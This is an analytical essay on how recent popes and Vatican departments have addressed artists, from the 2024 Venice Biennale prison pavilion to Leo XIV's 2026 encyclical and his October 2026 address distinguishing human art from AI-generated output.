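Ten months later Francis acted on his own request, at least in part, when the dicastery put the Holy See's pavilion for the 2024 art Biennale inside a women's prison still in use on the Venetian island of Giudecca. Its curators, Chiara Parisi and Bruno Racine, also had to work out what a "national pavilion" should be for the Vatican, a state that, as they observe in e-flux's *With My Eyes* (2024), has no national art scene and no exhibition building of its own. In the Holy See Press Office's *Press note of the Dicastery for Culture and Education* (2024), the organisers said they wanted visitors to notice people whom cultural debate often leaves out.

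The prison administration was a partner in the project, and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo was the main sponsor. The living artists were Maurizio Cattelan, Bintou Dembélé, Simone Fattal, Sonia Gomes, Claire Tabouret, the duo Claire Fontaine, and the director Marco Perego with his wife, the actress Zoe Saldaña. The curators also hung prints by Corita Kent, an American nun and activist, in the prison cafeteria. Cattelan, who painted two enormous dirty feet on the outside wall, was a bold choice because his most notorious sculpture shows John Paul II struck down by a meteorite. Barry reports in *Maurizio Cattelan, Zoe Saldana join iconoclastic Vatican Biennale exhibition inside women's prison* that the Vatican's culture minister didn't want to shrink from such artists.

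Some prisoners wrote poems, and Fattal copied lines of their writing onto slabs of lava stone along a prison corridor. Others lent photographs of their children, and Tabouret painted portraits from them. Perego made a short film about a woman's last day in prison and cast 21 of the inmates alongside Saldaña. Prisoners also guided the public through the show. The Holy See Press Office's *Workshops and daily guided tours continue at the Holy See Pavilion* (2024) adds that they took part in voluntary workshops on movement and writing, and worked with Cattelan on a special issue of a Vatican newspaper's street magazine.

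Francis came on 28 April 2024, the first pope to visit the Biennale. He met the women one by one in the courtyard, some of them in tears, and told them that prison could be the start of a "moral and material rebirth" (Winfield and Santalucia, 2024). According to The Tablet, one prisoner told him they had been "shocked and full of joy" when the organisers asked them to take part.

In *Meeting with Artists*, delivered in the prison chapel, Pope Francis (2024) compared art to the biblical cities of refuge, where people could escape blood vengeance. He wanted artists to build a network of such places against racism, xenophobia, inequality and the fear of the poor. He also named Frida Kahlo, Corita Kent and Louise Bourgeois, and hoped that contemporary art would teach people to value women's contribution.

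The art world was keen to get in. Buck, Cheshire and colleagues (2024), in *Venice Biennale 2024*, put the prison tour among the must-see pavilions, and Payne (2024), in *Venice Biennale 2024*, called it the exhibition's most coveted ticket. Scarcity added to the demand, since the prison admitted at most 100 visitors a day, in four groups of 25. Visitors had to hand over their phones before seeing the show.

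Two reviewers who took the tour were much less happy. In Artnet News' *The Vatican's Pavilion at the Venice Biennale* (2024), one asked what the prisoners would get from the project once the visitors had gone. The review's strongest evidence comes from Liri Longo, a former president of a cooperative that runs craft workshops in the prison. She thought art could do prisoners a lot of good, but that real participation takes much longer than a month and that the organisers had imposed this project "without really involving them". The reviewer also found Perego's film self-indulgent and disliked its scenes of a strip search and a shower. Giulia, a prisoner who acted in the film, called it very beautiful, but nobody had shown it to her before the public saw it.

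In Hyperallergic's *Inside the Vatican's Uncanny Venice Biennale Pavilion*, the main complaint was secrecy. Visitors could not ask the guides personal questions, and when the press asked about pay, the prison replied that this was confidential and something to settle internally. The reviewer concluded that the pavilion looked like "untransparent indentured labor". Untransparent is fair. Whether it was anything like indentured labour depends on terms that the prison didn't disclose, and the women on the tour described it differently. "I'm not an artist, but this was an opportunity to be one," said Marceby, a guide and poet, who enjoyed meeting people from outside every day. (She was, admittedly, speaking within earshot of a prison official.)

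In October 2026 Leo XIV told his guests, many of whom had worked on Vatican pavilions, that the prison pavilion had allowed the prisoners "to teach something about art" and had not been about bringing art into prison. The poems and the guided tours partly support this. But professional curators chose the artists, the artists mostly decided what to make, and Longo's account suggests that the prisoners had little say over the pavilion as a whole.

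### The Jubilee of February 2025

Francis's last approach to artists was the Jubilee of Artists and the World of Culture, which the Vatican planned for 15 to 18 February 2025 as part of that year's Holy Year. Francis was to meet the participants and then visit the Cinecittà film studios in Rome, but he went into hospital with bronchitis on 14 February, and the Vatican cancelled the meeting and the visit (McLellan, 2025, *Engagement with culture must be central to Catholic life, cardinal says*). The programme also included a meeting of directors from museums such as the Louvre. Cardinal Tolentino de Mendonça celebrated the Mass on 16 February and read the pope's homily to artists from more than 100 countries.

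Pope Francis (2025), in *Jubilee of Artists and the World of Culture*, preached on the Beatitudes, the sayings in which Jesus blesses the poor, the hungry and those who weep. He called artists guardians of beauty, as Benedict had, and also "guardians of the Beatitudes". He said they should listen to prisoners, refugees and the persecuted, and give a voice to people who have none. He anticipated the objection that a wounded world has more urgent needs than art, and replied that art is a need of the spirit and is itself a call to action.

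### Beauty, conscience and the margins

The emphasis of these approaches moved roughly from beauty under John Paul and Benedict to social conscience in 2023 and people at the margins in 2024 and 2025, but the later themes joined the earlier ones without replacing them. Francis's 2023 speech contains as much theory of beauty as criticism of society, and Benedict had already complained in 2009 about people who exploit the planet for the advantage of a few.

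The popes also changed how they described who needs artists. John Paul wrote that the Church needs art, and Benedict repeated it. Francis didn't mention Paul VI in his texts of 2023, 2024 and 2025. He said in Venice that "the world needs artists", and in the Jubilee homily that it needs prophetic ones. Leo XIV returned to the older wording in 2026, when he quoted Paul VI and added that the Church needs artists.

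None of these popes repeated the apology of 1964. The Vatican's preference for outside funding also changed little, from the donors of 1973 to Martini & Rossi and Intesa Sanpaolo.

None of them treated machines as a rival to artists either. This is hardly surprising for John Paul in 1999, who mentioned new technology only to welcome the people who used it, including artists of "the most recent technologies in the field of communication" in his appeal. The Vatican's first pavilion took the same approach. Studio Azzurro's installation surrounded visitors with an environment that responded to them, according to the Vatican Museums' *Studio Azzurro, In the beginning (and then)*. Benedict's test for true beauty depends only on how a work affects the people who encounter it, so it gives no reason to care whether a person or a program made the work.

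Francis's silence about AI is more interesting because image generators were in wide use by June 2023, and Sarah Andersen and other artists had been suing the companies behind them for five months. When he attacked "artificial" beauty in his speech that month, he meant cosmetic and commercial beauty. The English version of Pope Benedict XVI's speech also has "artificial", but he said *superficiale* ("superficial") in Italian.

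In the prison chapel, Francis did name commerce as a rival to art. He warned that the market can prey on creativity and end up coldly telling artists what to do. He said it was "more urgent now than ever" to distinguish art clearly from the market. Two and a half years later, Leo XIV made nearly the same appeal, this time about machines rather than the market.

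## How AI entered the Church's case for art, January 2025 to September 2026

Cardinal Tolentino de Mendonça read Francis's Jubilee homily to artists in February 2025. Less than three weeks earlier, he had signed *Antiqua et Nova*, a long Vatican note on how artificial and human intelligence relate. His department issued it jointly with the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. Francis approved the note on 14 January 2025, and it is dated 28 January. Leo XIV later treated machines as rivals to artists. The homily had not done so, but *Antiqua et Nova* already contained many of the ideas Leo used.

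### Creativity in *Antiqua et Nova*

The two departments wrote the note's 117 paragraphs mainly for people who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers, priests and bishops. The note has separate sections on work, medicine, schools, misinformation, surveillance, the environment and war, but none on art. Commonweal pointed out that the press worldwide focused on the calls for ethical oversight and regulation, although much of the text is about what a human being is. Creativity comes up mostly in that part, as one of the things that distinguish people from software.

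The departments conceded at the start that AI can learn from the results of human creativity and then make new "artifacts" with a speed and skill that "often rivals or surpasses what humans can do", including texts and images that nobody could tell from human ones. They therefore did not rely on a difference in how human and AI works look, sound or affect an audience.

The Vatican departments based their argument on a difference between human and machine makers. They argued that people who work on AI usually call a system intelligent if it gives appropriate responses, however it arrives at them. Their example was the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if people can't distinguish its behaviour from a human's. The departments objected that such a test covers only certain intellectual tasks and leaves out emotion, creativity and any sense of beauty,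 morality or religion. In their view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body.

The departments defined creativity in a footnote. They wrote that it allows people to produce new content or ideas, "primarily by offering an original viewpoint on reality", and that it needs a personal subject for its "full realization". An image generator produces new content, but it can offer a viewpoint only if there is someone there to have one, and the departments thought there was not. The word "full" leaves open the possibility that software has some lesser kind of creativity.

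The departments denied that software has a viewpoint, largely because it has not lived. A person's intelligence grows through a body, emotions, other people and a particular history, while an AI system learns from records of what people have experienced. The departments thought nobody could get from data alone what people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or even a sunset. This argument explains well why an artist's life matters to the work, but it is weaker as proof that nothing without such a life could create. Novelists write convincingly about wars they never saw by using other people's records, although they also draw on their own lives.

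Another footnote, which describes human thought as "a creative process that eludes programming", is less convincing. Nobody programs a modern image generator picture by picture, and the departments themselves mentioned AI systems that find solutions their programmers never foresaw. Unpredictability therefore doesn't distinguish people from software, and most of the argument has to rest on the absence of a subject in AI.

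The Vatican departments still thought AI could open "new horizons for creativity" in many professions, provided that it assisted people without replacing their judgment or degrading their creativity. Near the end of their document, they quoted the French Catholic writer Georges Bernanos, who was less afraid of machines than of people who grow up wanting only what machines can give them, a concern that in art applies to the audience.

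The departments also noted that people can no longer assume they know whether they are dealing with a human being or a machine. They called it a grave wrong to pass AI off as a person for fraud, and wanted its use in education to be transparent. This is a precedent for Leo's appeal to tell human and machine work apart, but the departments were thinking of people whom a chatbot or a fake video might deceive, rather than people looking at pictures.

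### The film address, November 2025

On 15 November 2025, six months after his election, Leo told a group from the world of cinema that the logic of algorithms tends to repeat what "works", whereas art "opens up what is possible" (Leo XIV, 2025, *Audience with representatives of the world of Cinema*).

Leo didn't mention AI anywhere in the speech, though this remark could be read as being about generative AI. Just before it, he had talked about the closure of cinemas and urged institutions not to give up on them. He went on to defend slowness, silence and difference in films, and said that not everything has to be immediate or predictable. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, took him to mean the algorithms that predict which stories will succeed, which is probably right. It also reported that cinemas in the United States and Canada had just had their worst summer since 1981, excluding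 the Covid shutdown. Such poor results give the industry an obvious reason to make more sequels.

The remark still matters for Leo's later case because it is about the works, not their makers. If software learns from past successes and produces more of the same, audiences should eventually notice the sameness. The claim is therefore easier to test than the one about a missing subject, and easier to refute, since a system that produced surprising films would be a counterexample. Studio executives repeated what worked long before they had computers, so Leo's contrast is really between formula and invention, and people produce both.

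Leo XIV also quoted Paul VI's 1965 line about the "friends of genuine art" and said he wished to "renew this friendship", which by the following October had become an alliance. He asked the film-makers to face violence, poverty, exile, loneliness, addiction and forgotten wars, and to explore pain without exploiting it. He did not ask them for religious subjects.

Toward the end he praised the collaboration that goes into a film, listing contributors from runners and electricians to make-up artists, screenwriters and special effects technicians. Generative AI could take over several of the jobs he listed, at least in part, but he didn't raise that problem until ten weeks later.

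### The communications message, January 2026

Popes write a message every year for the World Day of Social Communications, the Church's day for the media. USCCB's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026), a report on the US bishops' website, dates the release of the 2026 message to 24 January, the feast of the patron saint of journalists, and the day itself to 17 May.

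In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, Leo XIV (2026) began with the idea that a face and a voice are sacred because God gives them to one particular person. He thought software that simulates them interferes with human relationships as well as information. Most of the message is therefore about chatbots, social media and false content, but one paragraph is about art.

In it he wrote that AI systems had increasingly taken control of the production of texts, music and videos, and that much of the human creative industry was at risk of being dismantled and replaced with the label "Powered by AI". He offered no figures. Evidence from illustrators, who are probably among the artists worst affected, points to lost commissions and fewer uploads. That is serious, but well short of the dismantling Leo described, which he presented only as a risk.

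He also feared that audiences would become "passive consumers of unthought thoughts" and of anonymous products made without love. It isn't clear why the origin of a song should make its listeners passive. People can hum an advertising jingle without thinking much about it, even though a person wrote it. Leo's argument about people who stop making things themselves was stronger. He wrote that giving up creativity and handing one's imagination to machines would mean burying one's talents, as a servant does with his master's money in one of Jesus's parables. On this view, people lose something when they stop writing or drawing, even if the machine's work is better than theirs.

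Leo XIV complained that companies were reducing masterpieces of music, art and literature to "mere training grounds for machines". He objected to what this does to the standing of great works, and didn't say whether the companies should have asked permission or paid anyone. But later in the message he called for protecting the authorship and "sovereign ownership" of the work of journalists and other creators, and for clearly marking anything that AI had generated or manipulated. These requests are much closer to what working artists were demanding than anything in his October address.

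The October appeal sought an alliance with artists, but the section of this message headed "A possible alliance" is about AI tools. Leo wrote that the task was to guide digital innovation, not to stop it, so that people could make these tools their allies. This alliance would need three pillars: responsibility, cooperation and education.

He described a different responsibility for each group. Platform operators should look beyond maximizing profit, and developers should be open about the principles they use to design and moderate their models. Legislators should protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots and from deceptive content. Media companies should put the truth before a few more seconds of attention. This pillar also covers the labels and the protection of authorship.

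Leo called for cooperation because he believed no group could manage AI alone, and he named artists among those who should take part, alongside the technology industry, legislators, academics, journalists and teachers. He also called for education in media, information and AI at every level of schooling and for older people. He wanted people to learn how algorithms shape what they see, how the AI economy makes money, and why they should check an AI system's output.

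These remedies address deception much better than lost work. With a label, listeners can know that a song came from a machine, and a good teacher can get them used to checking. Neither helps musicians who lose work to AI unless enough listeners prefer human music once they know the difference. The protection of authorship that Leo called for could help more, but it would need laws or contracts, and he left the details to others.

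Tolentino de Mendonça's department helped the Vatican's communications department hold a conference on the message at a pontifical university in Rome on 21 May. Leo XIV spoke to the participants the next morning (*Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”*, 2026). He had signed his encyclical by then.

### What *Magnifica Humanitas* adds

Leo XIV himself spoke at the launch of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May (*Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (USCCB, 2026) includes a picture of him greeting Christopher Olah, a guest and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The article also reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for human development, told the audience that human beings always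 transcend "any possible technical simulation".

Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) covers work, war, migration and political power. It opens with the biblical story of the Tower of Babel, whose builders had one language, one technology and one direction. Leo wrote that they chose "homogenization over communion", and in October he named homogenization as one of the dangers facing culture.

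Before describing AI, he warned in paragraph 98 that statements about it quickly become outdated and that even the people who design these systems have only a limited understanding of how they work. He explained that developers "cultivate" an AI system more than they build it, because they create a framework in which it grows and do not design every detail. He added that its internal representations and computations are currently unknown.

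The claims in the next paragraph are far more confident. AI systems only imitate certain functions of human intelligence, though often faster and with greater computing capacity than people. They have no body, feel no joy or pain, and don't know from within what love, work or friendship mean. Their so-called learning is statistical adaptation to data and feedback, without inner growth. They can imitate language and simulate empathy, but "they do not understand what they produce".

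These two paragraphs are hard to reconcile. If nobody knows how these systems work inside, it seems rash to be sure that they lack understanding. Leo XIV would probably reply that their inner workings don't matter, because for him understanding depends on the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom, which a system without a body or relationships cannot have. Readers who accept this idea of understanding will accept his conclusion however much the software improves, but those who think understanding depends on how a system represents the world will consider the question open, since Leo himself says those representations are unknown.

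The argument needs only one more step to apply to art. An image generator that doesn't understand a picture can hardly mean anything by it, so the picture's only meaning would come from the people who request it or look at it. Leo did not take that step in paragraph 99, which is about AI in general. He turned to art in paragraph 122, the passage on the "spark" that he quoted in October.

Paragraph 100 begins the part of the encyclical headed "A valuable tool that requires vigilance". Leo granted that AI makes life easier by supplying information, analysis, media content and practical help quickly and simply, but said the same ease can make people rely on it too much, look for ready-made answers and "weaken personal creativity and judgment". He also allowed that AI's imitation of friendly human conversation can sometimes be helpful, but warned that it may mislead people and make them lose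 the desire for real relationships.

In this paragraph, Leo was concerned about AI's effect on the user's creativity, not on the picture. An illustrator who asks an image generator for twenty compositions may lose the habit of composing, or she may use them like reference photographs and draw something else. Leo cited no research on which is more common. But he didn't tell artists to avoid AI, and someone who uses it carefully could cite the encyclical in support.

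Many news reports led with Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI, which sounds more hostile than his explanation of it. He wrote that disarming AI means taking it out of the race for commercial and military dominance, breaking the hold of monopolies and making it fit for many cultures and ways of life. It doesn't mean rejecting technology, he wrote. He also argued that adopting AI more slowly at times is responsible and doesn't amount to opposing progress.

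Leo rejected the idea that AI is merely a neutral tool. Designers build priorities into a system when they decide what it measures, ignores and optimizes, so critics have to examine its design as well as its use. Leo was thinking of systems that decide who gets a job or a loan, but the point also applies to image generators. The training data their makers choose affects which styles and faces the generators produce most easily.

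His remarks about data are more awkward for artists. He wrote in paragraph 108 that data is the product of many contributors, and that society should find ways to manage it as a shared good and not leave it solely in private hands. He was criticizing the small number of companies that control it. But illustrators who want AI companies to ask permission are defending private rights in their own pictures, and a company could easily use the idea of a shared good against them. Leo had defended creators' ownership in January, and the paragraph on data doesn't mention works of art, so he probably didn't mean to withdraw that defense, though he did not explain how the two principles fit together.

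### Developers as authors

In paragraph 111 Leo appealed directly to AI developers. He told them that technological innovation can, in one sense, be a way for humans to share in God's act of creation. He said they must consider the values they embed in their systems as seriously as artists and writers must consider the values their works convey.

Leo XIV was giving engineers much the same dignity that John Paul II had given artists in 1999. He had good precedent, because the Vatican departments had already grouped science, technology and the arts together as ways people help God perfect the visible world.

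Leo used the comparison with authors only to explain responsibility, and he did not say that a well-made model is a work of art. The comparison also fits poorly with his description of AI systems as things developers cultivate. A novelist who finds that a chapter conveys the wrong values can rewrite it sentence by sentence. Developers can retrain a model and test it again, but they have less control over the result and, as Leo had pointed out, understand less about what happens inside it.

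Still, the paragraph makes it hard to simply oppose human creation to machines. People created image generators, and Leo thought they could be doing God's work when they did so. Any difference in kind must therefore be between an artist's picture and a generator's picture, not between artists and engineers.

The day after the encyclical was published, The Art Newspaper (2026) connected it with the Vatican's growing programme of contemporary art. Cristiano Grisogoni, a representative of the culture department, told the paper that Leo was following the path Francis had started. The department had opened a gallery near St Peter's Basilica the year before, under a programme curated by Donatien Grau, head of contemporary art at the Louvre. The gallery was showing work by the British artist George Rouy, and exhibitions by Yan Pei-Ming and Vivian Suter were planned for 2027.

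The connection between the encyclical and Grisogoni's comments was mainly the newspaper's. He had made the comments earlier in May, and they were about exhibitions, not AI. To art-world readers, the connection made the encyclical look like part of a wider effort on behalf of living artists. That reading is reasonable, but most of the encyclical is about other things.

### Paris, September 2026

Leo visited France from 25 to 28 September 2026 and spoke on the first day at the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He recalled that John Paul II had told UNESCO in 1980 that the human race lives by "art and reason", a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, and had concluded that people live a truly human life thanks to culture (Leo XIV, 2026, *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia*). Leo defined culture as the way of being through which people give meaning to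 everything they do.

This idea of culture is very broad, as is the Latin word *ars*, which covers any skilled making, including shipbuilding and engineering as well as painting. Aquinas's phrase therefore doesn't set art against technology. Leo distinguished between making things and giving them meaning. *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that AI can correlate data but cannot answer what life means.

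Together, these two claims imply that AI cannot produce culture by itself, however many songs and pictures it generates. Like paragraph 99 of the encyclical, the argument assumes that software has no life of its own from which to draw meaning. It doesn't require every work of art to explain what life means.

The pope's main complaint about AI at UNESCO was moral. He warned diplomats, academics and young delegates that people were casting human dignity aside for efficiency and productivity, according to Arocho Esteves (2026) in *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’*. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo* led instead with the sanctity of life and a society's care for its "littlest" members, and Catholic Culture's *The future depends on respecting the dignity of the human person* described the speech as wide-ranging.

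In his October address, Leo XIV reused a line about promoting culture from his speech at UNESCO in Paris a week earlier. At UNESCO he had applied it to education and science as well, and he was speaking of men and women in general, directly after his remarks on what makes life human. In a room of artists, it sounded more like a comment on their working lives.

Also on 25 September, Leo warned of a "paradise of machines", apparently when he met President Emmanuel Macron rather than at UNESCO. Fortune's *Pope Leo warns humanity risks losing itself in a 'paradise of machines'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says he wanted AI to remain a tool for human beings and not to displace or ultimately destroy them. Rothschild (2026), in *Pope*, quotes him on machines "invading and conditioning our daily lives", and Euronews' *Pope* (2026) reports his fear that AI could become an instrument of domination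 and injustice.

Deccan Chronicle's *Pope Warns A Paradise of Machines Could Undermine Humanity* (2026) placed the phrase among his broader concerns about scientific progress, life and human rights, and was not about art. "Paradise" is an odd word for a place that machines have invaded, because it suggests that people might like it there. That is close to what Bernanos had feared, and to Leo's own worry in January about audiences who consume whatever the machines produce.

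## The address of 2 October 2026

### The meeting

Four days after his trip to France ended, Leo received a group of artists and curators at the Vatican who were taking part in a meeting called "The Art of Possibility: Weaving Together". The Holy See Press Office's *Audience with artists and curators of the Meeting "The Art of Possibility"* (2026) places the audience in the morning and names the Dicastery for Culture and Education as the organiser. The rest of the notice is the pope's text, with no guest list and no programme that would show whether the artists discussed AI among themselves.

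Journalists described the guests slightly differently. *Papst dankt Biennale-Künstlern* (2026), a report by the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, says Leo spoke to the curators and artists who made the Holy See's pavilions at the Venice Biennale. *El Papa a los artistas*, the Colombian church newspaper El Catolicismo's version of a Vatican News report, calls them the dicastery's own artists and curators. In *Pope Leo Calls to Save Art From AI*, Lee (2026) wrote for Hyperallergic that several of them had contributed to the pavilion in recent years. Lee's wording is probably the safest, because Leo also thanked his audience for other contemporary art projects. He also greeted "Your Eminence" and "Your Excellencies", so at least one cardinal and a few bishops must have been in the hall.

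Wallpaper's *Patti Smith, Brian Eno and FKA Twigs will represent the Vatican* (2026) reports that 24 artists were to take part in this year's pavilion, but nothing in the Vatican's notice shows that any of the three stars attended the meeting, which may have been less glamorous than the pavilion's line-up suggests. Leo's guests had apparently qualified by having worked with the Vatican before, whereas a commission picked Benedict XVI's guests in 2009 mainly for their artistic standing.

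Leo did not explain the meeting's title. "Possibility" recalls his 2025 remark to film-makers that art opens up what is possible. The title's image of weaving appears once, only in the Italian text, where he described art as looking for the *trama* that joins facts together. *Trama* means both the weft of a cloth and the plot of a story, and the English text uses "thread" instead.

### From the prison to the search engine

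Leo began by giving thanks for the Venice pavilions and for the artists' willingness to walk alongside the Church, "also along new paths". His example was the 2024 pavilion in the women's prison on Giudecca. In the clumsy wording of the English text, its purpose was to let the prisoners "teach something about art and to us". In the Italian text, Leo XIV's *Artisti partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dal Dicastero per la Cultura e l'Educazione* (2026), the prison itself, with its often suppressed truth, taught something *to* art and to everyone else. The Italian version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on how much say the prisoners had in the exhibition.

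He supported the point by quoting his speech at Lourdes five days earlier, in which he said that a person is "worthy" simply by existing and being destined for eternity. On this view, people's worth comes before anything they do, including their crimes. Leo soon applied the same order to art, putting what a work is before how it looks. But the Lourdes line is about people, and alone it gives no reason to think a picture has any worth apart from its qualities.

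Leo then praised the motto of the 2026 pavilion, "The Ear is the Eye of the Soul", which he traced to Hildegard of Bingen, the twelfth-century abbess and composer. Kathpress adds that the pavilion took its title from the German film-maker Alexander Kluge, who died in 2026. Leo compared art to an antenna that picks up the great questions of the human heart and makes them audible, visible and shareable. These questions, he said, are sometimes like a cry but more often like a whisper.

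Leo, himself an Augustinian, then turned to Saint Augustine, whose *Confessions* open with a heart that is restless until it rests in God. He said that the same restlessness animates authentic art, and that the Church has therefore never considered art "merely decorative". Paul VI's admission that the Church had made do with cheap colour prints suggests that "never" is too strong. In Italian, Leo called art a fundamental "place of listening", where the Church can let itself be taught about people's aspirations and wounds. In the vaguer English version, art nurtures a "posture of listening". Leo described the Church as learning from artists, whereas Paul VI had regretted its failure to make them its pupils.

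The longest paragraph of the speech is about search engines. Leo said they offer thousands of instant answers but return what already exists and tend to give people what they already want. He called art a different kind of "search engine", one that works through questions instead of indexing, and said it goes beyond adding up facts to search for what connects them.

Two passages in *Magnifica Humanitas* explain this worry better than the speech does. In paragraph 140, Leo XIV wrote that the speed of answers and summaries could extinguish the desire to ask questions, which bears fruit only over time. In paragraph 128, he warned that technology which "merely classifies and optimizes what already exists" can become an obstacle to change and growth. Both descriptions fit a search engine, but they fit an image generator less well because it makes new pictures, so Leo needed a separate argument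 for it.

In the same paragraph, Leo XIV warned that homogenization is a great danger, alongside censorship, and added that noise can stop people from listening just as enforced silence can. Lee writes of homogenization "under AI", but Leo had not yet mentioned AI and was talking about technology and consumerism in general. When he used the word "homogenization" in paragraph 136 of the encyclical, he was thinking of the people who control digital platforms.

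The Italian word is *appiattimento*, or flattening. InfoVaticana's *El Papa pide una alianza entre la Iglesia y los artistas* (2026), a Spanish translation of the Italian text, keeps the image with *aplanamiento*, while El Catolicismo has *uniformización*, which is closer to the English. Homogenized works are too much alike, whereas flattened works lack depth and can still be very different from one another. Flattening suits the speech better, since Leo went on to praise art for digging deeper. In Italian he also said that the danger is "no longer" only censorship, so he seems to have thought of censorship as the older problem.

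One phrase in the English version is misleading. Leo praised art that *rallenta lo sguardo*, or slows the gaze, but the English has art that "draws our gaze", which any advertisement also does. He had also defended slowness to the film-makers, and it fits the rest of his sentence, about art that forces people to pause before something they cannot consume.

Then Leo quoted Paul VI's "We need you" and repeated it in his own name. Paul VI's reason was that preachers need artists' help to make an invisible world accessible. Leo added that the Church needs artists especially in the age of AI.

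### The argument about machines

AI takes up about 70 of the speech's roughly 750 words. That is less than a tenth, and about half of what Leo gave to search engines and homogenization. He stated his conclusions before his reasons. Put in the usual order, the argument runs like this:

1. A machine generates its output by statistical calculation from millions of images that other people made.
2. Algorithms lack the spark of the human.
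3. Authentic culture and art preserve that spark.
4. Therefore art and machine output differ in what they are, and this difference is more basic than any difference in how they look.
5. Therefore people urgently need to distinguish human art from what machines produce.

Leo's argument from the spark to a difference in kind depends on two assumptions that he did not state. The first is that the spark is part of what makes something art. If it were only something that good art tends to have, a picture without it might just be bad art. The second is that the spark can't reach a generated picture by another route, for example from the person who writes the request or from the human images in the training data.

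The phrase "even before an aesthetic one" suggests that Leo thinks the two also look or sound different, but his argument doesn't depend on that. This is prudent, because the Vatican had already conceded in *Antiqua et Nova* that people can't tell some generated texts and images from human ones. It also makes his appeal harder to act on, because if the difference lies in where a work came from, people may not be able to see or hear it and will have to rely on a label or the artist's word. Leo had asked for labels in January, but he didn't mention them to the artists.

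Leo also didn't say why telling them apart is urgent. Confusing two things that differ in kind doesn't necessarily harm anyone. The best reason in the speech probably comes from the earlier passage on listening, though Leo didn't draw the connection himself. If the Church goes to art to learn about people's wounds and hopes, a generated picture could mislead it, because nobody may have had the feelings that the picture seems to express.

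Leo also moved from "human art" in one sentence, which leaves room for other kinds of art, to plain "art" in the next, which, as he used it, does not. Eight days later he came closer to a definition when, according to Catholic Culture's *Art is an imitation of God's work, Pope tells museum directors*, he described art as a creative process in which human beings imitate God's work by shaping matter and giving it a transcendent meaning. By that definition, software can't make art, however good its pictures are. But this conclusion follows only from how the word is defined, so it gives people who use "art" more broadly no reason to stop.

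### The Italian, the English and the post on X

Leo and his drafters probably wrote the speech in Italian. It closes with the hope that the Church and artists can together safeguard the *magnifica umanità* entrusted to them. The Italian phrase echoes the encyclical's title much more clearly than the English "grandeur of humanity" does. The pope's post on X, as Scribner quotes it, differs from the Vatican's English text in several places and is closer to the Italian in one, so whoever wrote it may have translated the passage afresh.

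| | Italian text | Vatican's English text | Post on X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The urgency | *diventa urgente distinguere* | "we urgently need to distinguish" | "it is becoming urgent to distinguish" |
| The training data | *milioni di immagini altrui* | "millions of images created by others" | "millions of images created by others" |
| What algorithms lack | *la scintilla dell'umano* | "the spark of the human" | "the spark of humanity" |
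| The purpose of the alliance | *per custodire l'umano* | "for safeguarding what is human" | "to safeguard our humanity" |

*Altrui* means "other people's", so the Italian is slightly closer to the illustrators' complaint that AI companies used pictures that did not belong to them. "Created by others" refers only to who made the pictures. However, one possessive word is weak evidence of a claim about copyright.

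The two English versions of the phrase about the spark differ more. "The spark of the human" is awkward, but it is faithful to the Italian and can hardly mean anything except what makes people human. "Humanity", the word in the post, can also mean humankind or kindness, as in treating a prisoner with humanity. Someone who saw only the post could reasonably think Leo was saying that algorithms lack compassion. That reading is closer to the passage in the encyclical from which he took the image of the spark.

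The English also switches from "preserve" to "safeguard" where Leo's Italian uses one verb, *custodire* (to guard or keep), three times: authentic art guards the spark, the alliance exists to guard the human, and the Church and artists together can guard magnificent humanity. The repetition makes it easier to see that the alliance is supposed to do what, in Leo's view, art already does.

### The spark in *Magnifica Humanitas*

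Paragraph 122 of the encyclical is part of a passage in which Leo XIV argued against transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits. The paragraph itself does not mention AI. Leo thought that people often mature through illness, loss and failure, and that a life without any suffering would also be without love. In paragraph 121 he discussed evil, writing that even when people dehumanize themselves, "a small light continues to shine within humanity". He quoted the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who observed that the being who invented the gas chambers of Auschwitz also walked into them upright and in prayer.

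In paragraph 122 Leo wrote that because people know vulnerability, suffering and failure, they can still recognize the dignity of others, sense "a fraternity greater than ourselves" and see injustice as a scandal. He added that authentic culture and art "preserve this spark, resisting the normalization of evil", a sentence he quoted in October without its ending. His examples were Beethoven's Ninth Symphony as a desire for unity, Picasso's *Guernica* as a denunciation of dehumanization, and the film *Schindler's List* as a call to remember. Art was one of several reasons he gave not to despair of people, and in the next paragraph he turned to the Red Cross, the abolition of slavery and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

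The spark in the encyclical is therefore a moral capacity, and the threat to it is that people get used to evil. In the October address, the spark separates human art from the output of an algorithm.

That second use may go back to the day the encyclical came out. Aleteia's *Symphony, painting and movie that Pope Leo calls prophetic* (2026) presented the paragraph as about three works of art. But the European Union's ambassador, Martin Selmayr, was at the launch, and a note from the EU's diplomatic service, *Pope Leo XIV releases his first encyclical* (EEAS, 2026), records that he appreciated Leo's remark about the Ninth Symphony. According to the note, Leo gave the symphony as an example of art that preserves the spark of humanity and that AI can never replace or reproduce. The part about AI could be the ambassador's gloss, but Leo may well have connected the symphony to AI himself in May.

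The encyclical helps the October argument by giving some content to "the spark of the human", which would otherwise be little more than a name for whatever machines don't have. If people have this spark because they know what it is to suffer and fail, there is reason to expect software to lack it, since Leo holds that AI systems have no body and feel no pain. He makes a related point in paragraph 128, where he says that an error is a flaw to correct for an algorithm but can be the start of a profound change for a person.

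The encyclical's spark doesn't separate human works from machine-made ones, because people produce propaganda too. A poster that makes an atrocity look normal is as human in origin as *Guernica*. Leo can exclude the poster because he wrote only of "authentic" art, but then he is distinguishing between human works. Much human art also has little to do with resisting the normalization of evil. It would be hard to show that a still life of lemons does this, and odd to conclude that it therefore isn't art.

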